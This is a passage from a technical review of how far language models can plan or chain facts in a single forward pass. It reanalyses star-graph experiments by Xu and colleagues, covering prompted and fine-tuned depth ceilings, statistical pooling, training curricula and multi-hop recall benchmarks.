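Later work has mostly narrowed the original conclusion. Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure but traced part of it to the shuffled edges, the model's restriction to attending to earlier positions, and overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training graphs. A model that could attend in both directions learned the task consistently once its training data included the same graph with different targets. Frydenlund (2025) got models with the usual restriction to learn the task through ordinary next-token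 prediction. On small graphs, several training changes worked, such as hiding some of the earlier answer tokens, varying the length of the branches, or sometimes placing the target partway along a branch. Each gave the model easier versions of the same problem to build on. Several left the shortcut available, so removing it was not essential. None worked well on larger graphs.

Others changed what the model learns to predict. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models trained to predict several tokens ahead succeeded where next-token training failed. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. These models solved close to 100% of the graphs at every size tested.

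*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with diffusion models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order. Both could learn to write the whole route, but the ordinary models needed far more training examples as the graphs grew. The diffusion models had learned to fill in the route backwards from the target, so that each step was a single lookup. When the models were asked for only the first node, this advantage disappeared and both kinds needed similar amounts of data. Asking for one node therefore suits a test of direct answers, because it prevents models from spreading the work over several written tokens in this way.

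Frydenlund questioned whether the star-graph task measures planning. In one experiment, models had to list the first node of every branch together with the branch's end, which requires no choice between branches. They could put the first nodes in the right order but usually could not match them to the correct ends. Frydenlund concluded that the difficulty lies in reconstructing a branch from shuffled edges, not in planning, and warned against using the task as a stand-in for search in natural data. I think Frydenlund is right that "planning" is the wrong word, because backtracking doesn't involve comparing options. The objection matters less for Xu and colleagues' use of the task, because a model must still connect m − 1 edges to rebuild a branch before it writes anything.

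## Planning depth with no examples and with a few

With no solved examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved nearly every star graph of depth 3 but did no better than guessing at depth 8. Adding three solved examples raised its scores considerably, most at depths 5 and 6, and raised its reported depth ceiling from 5 to 7. The size of that increase depends on how one calculates the ceiling, because without examples GPT-5.4 fell one graph short of the threshold at depth 6.

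### The scores

Xu and colleagues tested five models by prompting alone. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version). The others were Alibaba's open models Qwen 2.5-32B, Qwen 3-8B and Qwen 3-32B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of weights. The few-shot prompt included three solved graphs with the same depth and number of branches as the test graph. These examples showed which node was correct but not how to find it.

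The table gives skill averaged over the five branch factors (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10).

| Model | Solved examples | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | Three | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 3-32B | None | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
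| Qwen 3-32B | Three | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | None | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Three | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3-8B | None | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Three | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The standard error is about 0.03 for the GPT models' averages and less than 0.01 for the Qwen models', because the Qwen models were tested on about twenty times as many graphs. Only GPT-5.4 was tested at depths 7 and 8. Without examples, its average skill was 0.09 at depth 7 and −0.02 at depth 8. With examples, it did better than guessing at depth 7 but not at depth 8.

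Examples helped most where a model already succeeded some of the time. GPT-4o gained about 0.25 at depth 3 and 0.22 at depth 4, but almost nothing at depths 5 and 6, where it had performed at about chance level without examples. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve at depth 3 but gained 0.44 at depth 6.

GPT-5.4's skill drops too steeply with depth to be explained by a small, constant error rate per step. A graph of depth 4 takes three lookups if the model backtracks from the target. Without examples, its skill at that depth was 0.86, which would mean that each lookup succeeded about 95% of the time. Five lookups at that rate would give a skill of about 0.77 at depth 6, but the actual skill was 0.19. With examples, the same calculation predicts 0.99 at depth 6, but the actual skill was 0.63. Later steps must be harder for the model than earlier ones. This could happen if it were running out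 of usable layers or had learned a procedure that works only on short branches.

### Depth or size

Deeper graphs also have more edges, so a model might fail on them because the list is long. Star graphs make it possible to vary depth and size separately. One with two branches of depth 6 has 13 nodes, while one with ten branches of depth 3 has 31. Xu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o failed on the smaller, deeper graph and succeeded on the larger, shallower one. With examples, its skill was 0.10 on the first and 0.80 on the second.

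GPT-5.4's scores without examples are stronger evidence of this. Its skill was 0.10 on the graph with 13 nodes and 0.88 on a graph of depth 4 with 41 nodes. At depth 5, going from two branches to ten increased the graph from 11 nodes to 51, and skill rose from 0.28 to 0.51.

The number of branches still matters near the limit of what a model can do. At depth 4 with examples, GPT-4o's skill was 0.46 with five branches and 0.07 with ten. At depth 6, GPT-5.4's skill fell from 0.61 to 0.36 with the same increase in branches. So depth is the main cause of the failures, as Xu and colleagues conclude, but the number of branches also contributes.

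*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) also found both effects, using a different kind of test. Eight frontier models had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. In the original benchmark, longer proofs nearly always came with longer prompts, so the results could not separate the effects of depth and length. When the experimenters varied the two separately, greater depth and greater length each lowered accuracy by a comparable amount. The models could write out their reasoning, so the result does not directly apply to immediate answers, but it is a good reason to vary size and depth separately in any such test.

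The examples may add to the problem of size. A few-shot prompt holds four graphs, and if all of them number their nodes from the same small range, an edge such as 7-5 in an example looks the same as an edge of the test graph. At depth 4, examples gave GPT-4o 15 to 25 more correct answers per 100 graphs when the graphs had two to five branches. With ten branches, where the prompt lists 160 edges, it went from 21 correct to 16. Chance could explain that drop, but it probably doesn't explain why the gain seen with fewer branches is absent.

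### What the examples supply

Solved examples could help by showing the model the answer format, the kind of graph to expect and what counts as the right node. They might also lead the model to a better method of finding that node.

Format can explain very little of the improvement in the GPT models. The zero-shot prompt already contains a sample answer in tags, and GPT-5.4 got 486 of 500 graphs right at depth 3 with that prompt, so at most 14 replies there can have failed because of their format. Scores on the deepest graphs suggest that format failures aren't common there either, though a model might be more likely to write an explanation instead of a bare answer. Picking one of the source's neighbours at random would get about 138 of 500 right across the five branch factors, and a model that often replied in the wrong format should score well below that. GPT-5.4 got 134 right at depth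 8, and GPT-4o got 142 at depth 5 and 127 at depth 6, all close to the score for guessing.

GPT-4o's results are more informative because examples raised its score at depth 3 from 382 to 470. If bad formatting had caused that difference, about a fifth of its replies without examples would have been unusable, and it should then have got only about 112 right at depths 5 and 6.

The same figures show that both models could interpret most of the task without examples, since their answers were evidently neighbours of the source. Qwen 3-8B was less reliable. On graphs of depth 5 with two branches, its skill was −0.18 without examples and −0.16 with three. A model would get a skill of −0.18 if it named neither neighbour in 18% of its replies and guessed between the two in the rest.

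Examples could still show GPT-5.4 that every branch has the same length, and what that length is, so that it can stop at the right point.

Whether examples also changed the model's method is harder to say. Three graphs with bare answers don't spell out a procedure, so they are more likely to bring out one that the model learned in training than to teach it a new one. The scores at different branch factors offer a clue about which. A model that traced one branch and otherwise guessed among the rest would have a skill of 1/(k − 1), which falls quickly as branches are added:

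| Branches | Tracing one branch, then guessing | GPT-5.4 at depth 5, no examples | GPT-5.4 at depth 5, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4's skill does not fall in this way in either condition. The figures fit a model that solves the same share of the graphs however many branches they have and guesses on the rest. Either backtracking from the target or merging edges into longer segments would produce this pattern. Examples seem to have raised the share of graphs it solves. They could have made its method more reliable or led it to use a different method that is also unaffected by the number of branches, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

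The comparison is also weakened because the two prompts differ in more than the examples. The zero-shot prompt puts the instructions about what to find after the graph, while the few-shot prompt puts them at the start and the test graph last. With the few-shot prompt, a model therefore has the instructions before it processes the edges, but with the zero-shot prompt it has dozens of extra positions after the target in which to compute. These differences might favour either prompt. Unlike repeats of the question, which can replace examples in some mathematics tests, the examples give no extra room to work on the test graph because they come before it.

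Three more prompts would help show where the gain comes from. The few-shot prompt with its examples removed would show how much of the gain comes from the order of the instructions. Examples that give a randomly chosen neighbour as the answer would keep the format and the shape of the graph but remove information about which neighbour is right. If they helped as much as correct examples, the model would not be learning anything from the answers. Examples of depth 3 before a test graph of depth 6 would show whether the gain depends on the examples and the test graph having branches of the same length.

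### Recounting depth 6

A pass at any one branch factor is enough for a depth to count, but GPT-5.4 without examples failed at depth 6 on all five. Its published skills convert back into these numbers of correct answers out of 100:

| Branches | Expected from guessing | GPT-5.4 without examples | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 72 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 47 | 55 |
| 4 | 25 | 42 | 46 |
| 5 | 20 | 38 | 39 |
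| 10 | 10 | 25 | 26 |
| All five | 138.3 | 207 | about 180 |

GPT-5.4 missed the threshold by one correct answer with five branches and again with ten. With ten branches it got 25 right. A guesser would do at least that well about 1.3 times in 100,000, just above the limit of once in 100,000.

It also beat the expected score at every branch factor, and a rule that looks at each one separately throws this away. For a guesser, the number of correct answers over all 500 graphs has a variance of

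Σ 100 × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k) = 25 + 22.2 + 18.75 + 16 + 9 ≈ 91

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 9.5. GPT-5.4's total of 207 is 68.7 above the expected 138.3, or about 7.2 standard deviations. A guesser would score this high less than once in a billion tries. GPT-5.4 could therefore solve some graphs of depth 6 without examples, and its zero-shot ceiling should be at least 6.

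The reported ceiling of 5 was also partly luck. If the accuracies in the table are GPT-5.4's true ones and the test is repeated on 500 new graphs, the model has a nearly 80% chance of passing with at least one branch factor, which would raise the reported ceiling to 6 or more.

At depth 7, GPT-5.4 got 167 of 500 right without examples, three standard deviations above the score expected from guessing. Guessing would do this well about once in 500 tries, so the result is suggestive but well short of the standard that Xu and colleagues set. At depth 8, the model got 134 right, which is consistent with guessing.

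Pooling the branch factors changes two of Xu and colleagues' comparisons. They write that GPT-5.4 extends GPT-4o's zero-shot depth by only one step, from 4 to 5. In the pooled test, GPT-5.4 reaches 6 and GPT-4o stays at 4, so the gap is two steps. The gain from examples may be smaller than the two steps they report, because GPT-5.4's few-shot ceiling of 7 is only one step above 6. But pooling could also raise the few-shot ceiling if the model only narrowly failed at depth 8.

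### Unequal tests

The number of test graphs affects the ceiling even more than the choice between separate and pooled tests. On graphs of depth 4 with five branches, Qwen 3-32B had a zero-shot skill of 0.12, or about 30% correct. It passed because about 24% is enough with 2,048 graphs. At depth 6 with five branches, GPT-5.4 had a skill of 0.23, almost twice as high, but failed with only 100 test graphs.

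As a result, Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o have the same zero-shot ceiling of 4, although at that depth Qwen 3-32B's average skill is 0.06 and GPT-4o's is 0.22. With the same accuracy on 100 graphs per setting, Qwen 3-32B's ceiling would have been 3, and Qwen 3-8B would not have passed at any depth.

Testing GPT-5.4 on 200 graphs per setting would probably have changed its result. The pass marks would have dropped to roughly 39%, 34% and 21% with four, five and ten branches, below the 42%, 38% and 25% it scored. Each answer is only a few tokens long, so the extra cost would have been modest.

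### A ceiling at half skill

A ceiling can also be defined as the greatest depth at which a model still succeeds at a stated rate. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a small looped model, counts a model as holding a depth if its accuracy is at least 75% there and at every smaller depth, with 120 questions per depth. In one of its tasks, each person in a chain says that another is lying or telling the truth, and the model must work out whether the last one is truthful. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on that task, so 75% is a skill of 0.5.

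Applying the same standard to average skill on star graphs gives quite different ceilings:

| Model | Beats guessing, no examples | Beats guessing, three examples | Skill of 0.5, no examples | Skill of 0.5, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | At least 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 4 | 4 | Below 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 3 | 4 | Below 3 | Below 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 3 | 3 | Below 3 | Below 3 |

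A larger test raises a ceiling based on beating chance, but it only makes a half-skill ceiling more precise. GPT-4o and Qwen 3-32B no longer tie without examples, and GPT-5.4 still gains at least two steps from examples.

Any cut-off still hides differences in skill. Examples doubled GPT-4o's average skill at depth 4, but neither of its ceilings moved. Interpolating linearly between neighbouring depths to find where average skill crosses 0.5 recovers some of this detail. With examples, the crossing point moves from about 3.4 to 3.9 for GPT-4o, and from about 4.9 to somewhere beyond 6 for GPT-5.4. Qwen 3-32B reaches a half-skill ceiling of 3 with an average of 0.504, which could have fallen below 0.5 on a slightly different set of graphs.

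The most useful result to publish is therefore the whole curve of skill against depth, with error bars and the same number of graphs for every model. Papers should also give the number of correct answers for each depth and branch factor, so that readers can pool them or apply their own cut-off. A single figure is sometimes convenient, but the right one depends on the question. To find out whether a model can ever do six-edge planning without writing, readers should use a ceiling based on beating chance and pool the data to make full use of it. The half-skill ceiling is better for judging whether the model does it dependably.

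### Models from later in 2026

Nobody appears to have published prompted star-graph scores for a model newer than GPT-5.4. The nearest recent evidence is *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026), which reports tests of 15 open models with reasoning off, including versions of Kimi, DeepSeek and Nvidia's Nemotron. The largest had 2.8 trillion weights.

One of their tasks resembles following a single branch of a star graph. The prompt contains a chain of facts about things with invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that use the same relations. An example question is what year a film's director was born, and longer questions chain up to six such lookups. Kimi got 99% right with three lookups, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. DeepSeek was at chance by five lookups and Nemotron by six.

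GPT-5.4 with examples had a skill of 0.63 on star graphs of depth 6, which also take five lookups when a model backtracks. Kimi's 58% corresponds to a skill of about 0.55 if a guesser picks among the ends of the 17 chains. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because a question about chained facts gives the relation to use at each step and a list of bare edges does not. Still, the strongest model in each test begins to fail after a similar number of lookups.

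The models did far worse on Detkov and colleagues' other task, which used random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes with about three edges per node. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a neighbour of a given node correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but they were right only 9% to 40% of the time when asked for a node exactly two edges away, and 12% to 24% at three edges. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because so many nodes lie at those distances that guessing often works. By a rough calculation, a node picked at random would be right about 15% of the time at two edges and about a quarter of the time at three.

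This problem is harder than the star graph in a way that planning depth does not measure. On a branch of a star graph, every node leads to just one new node. In a random graph, a node may lead to several, and the model must also rule out any node that has a shorter route back to the start. A planning depth of 7 on star graphs is therefore weak evidence of how far a model can plan ahead in a graph where paths divide and rejoin.

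Anyone with access to OpenAI's API could run the star-graph test on the GPT-6 models that still let users turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra doesn't, so a score for it would be harder to get. The score would also be harder to interpret if the model loops some of its layers, as Fortune (2026) reported. In *SanSi*, a looped model trained on chains of up to eight steps held depth 3 on the liar task after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with about three times as many weights, held only depth 3 after the same training. If Astra did well on deep star graphs, looping could explain the result as much as size or training, so the result would not show that ordinary transformers had passed the depths at which GPT-5.4 failed.

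## Depth reached by training and depth reached by prompting

A prompted model has to trace a branch with whatever method it already has, while fine-tuning on star graphs gives it a chance to learn one. The depth it then reaches depends on whether training finds weights that solve the task, which Xu and colleagues call discovery, and on how long a branch those weights can trace in one forward pass, which they call execution. Their main claim is that discovery fails first.

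Showing that suitable weights exist is much easier than showing that training will produce them. Ma and Sojoudi construct weights for much deeper models, but their proof about training covers only a two-layer mechanism. It also fixes the first layer in advance and assumes a set of training graphs with a special symmetry.

### One depth at a time, answers only

Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of planning depth and branch factor, then tested it on new graphs of the same kind. They trained each copy to predict only the first node of the route, so nothing in its training identified the nodes in between. They kept the depth fixed for each copy because a model that sees several depths can learn the short graphs first and build on them, and they wanted to know whether it could find the method without that help.

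| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth learned | Branch factors learned at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million weights) | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | All five |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | All five |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

One step deeper, every model performed at chance with every branch factor. Each run ended with a skill of either at least 0.96 or at most 0.08, whereas GPT-5.4's prompted skill declined gradually with depth.

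Size helped most with the number of branches. Qwen 2.5-7B learned graphs with ten branches, which the small transformer could not, but it reached no greater depth. Each Qwen 3 model learned one step more than the Qwen 2.5 model of the same or nearly the same size, so what a model learns before fine-tuning seems to matter too.

The failures near the limit do not follow difficulty in any obvious way. Qwen 3-8B learned depth 4 with three, four, five and ten branches but not with two, even though two branches give the smallest graph and allow elimination. GPT-4o learned depth 5 with every branch factor except four. Luck in individual training runs is a plausible cause of these failures.

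Results on this kind of task depend a lot on luck. Saparov and colleagues saw large differences between runs that varied only in their random starting point. When Frydenlund used Bachmann and Nagarajan's original data set-up but changed the position of the target from example to example, 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

Xu and colleagues give one score per setting, so the evidence that a model fails at depth 6 is five runs, one for each branch factor. If each run had a one-in-five chance of success, a model would still fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o would both do so about one time in nine. Their ceilings of depth 5 may therefore be one step too low.

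### Where training gets stuck

The small transformer learned in two stages. First, its accuracy on new graphs rose to 1/k, because it had learned to name one of the source's k neighbours. Then its accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at 1/k. In the runs that stayed at 1/k, the loss on the training graphs kept falling while the loss on new graphs rose, which means the model was memorising the training graphs. With ten branches, the small transformer never completed the first stage. The language models always completed it and failed only in the second stage.

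A plateau at 1/k fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's point that partial progress towards the first node does not reduce the loss. For the version in which the model writes the whole route, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) similarly attributes the failure to optimisation and describes tracing back from the target as a simple algorithm.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a theorem about a related task, in which a model follows a chain of s steps among N items. It considers learners that work from statistics of their training examples, as gradient training roughly does. With a realistic amount of computation and only final answers to learn from, such a learner needs at least N^(cs) examples, for some constant c. If training instead starts with single steps and doubles the chain length at each stage,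 a transformer with about log s layers can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in N and s.

Adding layers did not get the small transformer to depth 4, and neither did adding attention heads or widening its vectors. Xu and colleagues tried two to eight heads instead of one, and vectors of 256 and 512 numbers instead of 128. The versions with eight heads or 512-number vectors failed even at depth 3 with five branches, which the original had learned.

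### Deeper graphs at test time

Xu and colleagues tested each language model on depths 3 to 10, using the copy trained on the hardest setting that model had learned. GPT-4o's copy had trained only on graphs of depth 5 with ten branches. All the copies did almost perfectly up to their training depth, and all except Qwen 2.5-7B's did better than guessing at least one step beyond it.

Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about the limit. Their abstract puts it at eight steps, but their results section reports that, after training at depth 5, Qwen 3-32B stayed above chance up to depth 8 and GPT-4o up to depth 9. The abstract's figure matches Qwen 3-32B and is the safer one to quote. Both figures are the greatest depth at which a model still did better than guessing, and performance fell steadily beyond the training depth.

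The best evidence for separating discovery from execution comes from GPT-4o. When trained directly on depth 6, it learned only to name a neighbour of the source, but after training on depth 5 it could solve some graphs of depth 6 and beyond. So with the right weights, GPT-4o can trace a six-edge branch at least some of the time, and training on depth 6 failed to find those weights.

The wrong answers on deeper graphs were often on-path errors: the model named a node on the correct branch, but too far from the source. These made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. Copies stuck in the first stage of learning didn't show this pattern. (The paper's definitions of the error types compare distances with k, the number of branches. They separate the branches correctly only if k is a slip for m, the depth.)

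Xu and colleagues take on-path errors as a sign that execution has a ceiling too, because the model finds the right branch but cannot finish tracing it. A simpler explanation for Qwen 2.5-7B is that it learned to always make two lookups and then answer. It trained only on depth 3, where the answer is always two lookups from the target, so this procedure would get every depth-3 graph right. On depth 4 it would stop one node short every time, however many layers the model had left. Nothing in training required the model to check whether it had reached a neighbour of the source.

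The copies of Qwen 3-32B trained at depths 3, 4 and 5 could distinguish between these explanations. If a copy makes a fixed number of lookups, its on-path errors should fall two, three or four edges from the target, depending on its training depth. If a copy runs out of layers, the errors should fall at about the same distance in all three copies.

More capable models made a smaller share of on-path errors. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models learn several methods at once. They may also have learned to check for the source, which would help explain why they succeeded at depths beyond those in their training.

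### Training that includes easier steps

Three other ways of training got past the limits of fixed-depth, answer-only training. In each, the model had something simpler to learn first.

The first is to mix depths. Saparov and colleagues filled every batch with equal proportions of problems that needed different amounts of look-ahead. Their model trained on 883 million examples, with no fixed training set to memorise, and learned to look as far as 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that guided the model to the method, but strictly it was not one, because the graphs did not go from easy to hard. A model trained on up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14, but nothing further.

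Frydenlund's experiments suggest that the mixture mattered more than the amount of data. Small models trained on 100 million freshly generated star graphs of a single size failed even at depth 4 with two branches, a graph of only nine nodes. They could learn the task when the branches varied in length. Varying the number of branches did not seem to help. (These models had to write the whole route, which left the Clever Hans shortcut open to them.)

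Mixing depths also has limits. As Saparov and colleagues allowed larger graphs, fewer of their 14 runs per size succeeded, and at the largest sizes almost none did. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models needed about as much training as smaller ones to find the solution.

Xu and colleagues regard training on mixed depths as help that hides whether a model can discover the method by itself. That is fair for their question, but ordinary training text also contains short and long versions of many problems, so a model that learns to trace chains from it has had some of the same help. Fixed-depth training is therefore a harder test of discovery than most of the training a language model gets before release.

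The second way is to have the model write out the route. Xu and colleagues trained models to start at the target and write each node on the way back to the answer. All the language models learned this within about 20 updates to their weights and were nearly perfect even at depth 20. At the paper's batch sizes, 20 updates used roughly 640 graphs for the smaller Qwen models and 160 for the larger ones. The small transformer also solved depth 20, except on graphs with ten branches.

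Xu and colleagues conclude that the task is easy once a model has been shown the method. They are right, but writing out the route also makes the method easier to carry out, because each token then needs only one lookup. Success at depth 20 with written steps is therefore not evidence that a model could do 19 lookups in a single pass.

The third way, gradual removal of the written steps, does test that. Xu and colleagues used implicit chain of thought (ICoT), a method by Deng and colleagues. The small transformer first learned to write the full route back from the target. The researchers then removed the first node from the text it had to produce, then the first two, and so on until only the answer remained. With each removal, the model had to do one more lookup internally.

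With two branches, this took the small transformer to depth 6, with a skill of at least 0.99 at every depth on the way. The same 8-layer design had failed at depth 4 when it trained on answers alone, so a lack of layers cannot have caused that failure, at least with two branches.

With three or more branches, gradual removal got no further than depth 3, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small model's limited capacity. But at depth 7 the model got every graph wrong at every branch factor, which gives the lowest possible skill score (−1 with two branches, for example). With k branches, a model that couldn't trace them could still have named a neighbour of the source and been right 1/k of the time. Training seems to have broken down at that depth, so these scores are weak evidence about capacity.

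More recent work on larger models suggests that capacity is not the main limit. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) also reports that answer-only training on star graphs fails after a few steps. However, models that received a training signal for the intermediate steps got at least five times deeper without written reasoning. The ceiling of 3 to 5 steps is therefore a limit on what answer-only training finds, far below what transformers of this kind can carry out.

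### From GPT-5.4's prompted score to what it could learn

Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so their only evidence about a stronger model is the maximum depth of 7 it reached with few-shot prompting. They argue that prompting and fine-tuning reached similar depths in the models where they could try both. Since GPT-5.4 failed at depth 8 even with solved examples, they think the limitation is unlikely to disappear suddenly in the most capable models.

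| Model | Best prompted depth | Greatest depth learned by direct training | Greatest depth above chance after training on shallower graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 4 | 4 | At least 5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 3 | 4 | At least 5 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 | 8 or 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | Not tested | Not tested |

Their premise is correct, since direct training matched prompting in one model and beat it by one step in the other three. But if training always does at least as well as prompting, that implies only that GPT-5.4 could learn depth 7 or more. Setting an upper limit also requires assuming that the gap would stay at one step or less in a much stronger model. The evidence for that assumption comes from four models, three of them from the same family.

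The comparison also mixes discovering a method with carrying it out. A prompted score measures how well a model carries out a method it already has, so it is better compared with the last column, where the gap is much larger. GPT-4o went from depth 4 with prompting to depth 8 or 9 after training on 100 graphs of depth 5. This exceeds GPT-5.4's prompted ceiling of 7, although GPT-5.4 was far better at the task before any training. If fine-tuning also added four steps to GPT-5.4's ceiling, it would reach depth 11. This extrapolation is rough, but no less reasonable than assuming a gap of one step.

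Prompted scores also depend on the prompt. Three solved examples raised GPT-5.4's reported maximum depth from 5 to 7, and a better prompt might raise it further. Prompting therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

Another weakness is the small amount of training. GPT-4o was trained on 100 graphs per setting, which Xu and colleagues say is the size OpenAI recommends, and saw each one ten times. The Qwen models saw each graph only once. With 10,000 or 2,000 graphs and the paper's batch sizes, that comes to only about 250 to 310 updates, compared with nearly 50,000 for the small transformer. A language model stuck at 1/k after 300 updates might have needed more training.

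Xu and colleagues accept that more data might raise the ceiling but doubt that it would be enough, partly because performance falls so sharply, from perfect at one depth to chance at the next. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) provide a good counterexample in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts and on questions that chain two, three or four of those facts, supervising only the final answer. On the larger of their two data sets, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of two. Chains of three took ten times as many, and chains of four a hundred times as many.

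The model got 6.3% of the four-fact questions right when trained on a million questions, and 100% when trained on two million. Anyone who had stopped at a million would also have seen perfect scores on three-fact questions, and might have concluded that the model could not chain more than three facts.

Star graphs may not need data on this scale. Yao and colleagues traced most of the need for data to the number of ways 20 kinds of relation can combine, whereas a star graph repeats a single kind of step. GPT-4o also had the fewest training graphs and still got as deep as any other model, so differences in data do not explain the ranking. In Frydenlund's experiments, a small transformer failed even with 100 million fresh graphs, which shows that more graphs of the same depth can be useless, at least for a model that small. The counterexample undermines the argument from the sharp drop but does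 not show that more data would have taken GPT-4o to depth 6.

Newer models may also differ from GPT-5.4. In an informal test of chained arithmetic without reasoning tokens, GPT-6 Astra handled chains roughly three to four times as long as the other OpenAI models (*recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*).

Researchers can run a better test without OpenAI's permission, because some of the open models that Detkov and colleagues tested are far larger than Qwen 3-32B, and anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune them. They could do several runs at each depth, enlarging the training set until the results stop changing, to see whether answer-only training still gets no further than about depth 5. A second set of runs on mixed depths would show how much of that limit comes from training on one depth at a time.

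## Chaining facts from memory without writing them down

A question that chains facts gives the model only a starting point and the kinds of link to follow, whereas a star graph prompt includes every link it needs. The model has to recall the facts from its weights. One of Greenblatt's examples is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. This is a two-hop question because it takes two fact lookups, or hops. The bridge between the two facts, the number 86, appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that answers immediately must work it out internally or reach "radon" some other way.

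*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes a chain of k hops as

e_(i+1) = r_i(e_i), for i = 0, …, k − 1

where e_0 is the item named in the question, each r_i is a relation such as "age at death", and e_k is the answer. The items from e_1 to e_(k−1) are the bridges.

### How recall differs from searching a graph

Every step in a star graph is the same operation, so any layer that has learned to follow an edge can follow all of them. A recalled fact, however, may be available only in certain layers. Earlier research suggests that models store each fact mostly in the feedforward modules of a few neighbouring layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025) explains how this can prevent a model from combining two facts in one forward pass. To name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a model must first recall that he died at 86. If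 it stores his age around layer 10 and the elements around layer 20, one forward pass can use both facts. If the positions are swapped, the pass has already gone beyond the layers that store the elements by the time the model recalls the 86.

Models also have less scope to join links in parallel when recalling facts than when searching a graph, where doing so can shorten the search. A model cannot look up the right element before it has the number, unless it looks up every element that might be needed. A hop count should therefore track sequential steps more closely than planning depth does, provided the model takes those steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that it is unclear whether the model does, because it might have stored the combined relation instead.

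### Right answers without the bridge

A model may answer a two-step question correctly without recalling the intermediate fact. For example, working out which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born requires recalling that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model could answer "the United States" without recalling 1984, either because Johansson's name appeared near "United States" in many training documents or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

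In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset to block both routes. They combined facts that people rarely write about together, such as a person's birth year and that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and dropped every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document.

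To catch guessing, the researchers asked each model the question again with the specific information removed, for example replacing Johansson's name with "the person". If the model got both versions right, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded replies that included the bridge, such as "1984, United States". The final score covers only cases where the model could answer both single-hop questions.

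| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall score is close to the score for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because facts about countries appear together more often in training data. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they found internal traces of the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year, so some of the failures with years probably happen at the first lookup. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it scored 92.8%.

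On a comparison set without these filters, scores were about three times as high. The filters can also make a score too low, because the test for guessing removes only correct answers, and the model may have used the bridge for some of them even if it could have guessed. No one outside the companies can confirm that the filters caught every shared document in a closed model's training data.

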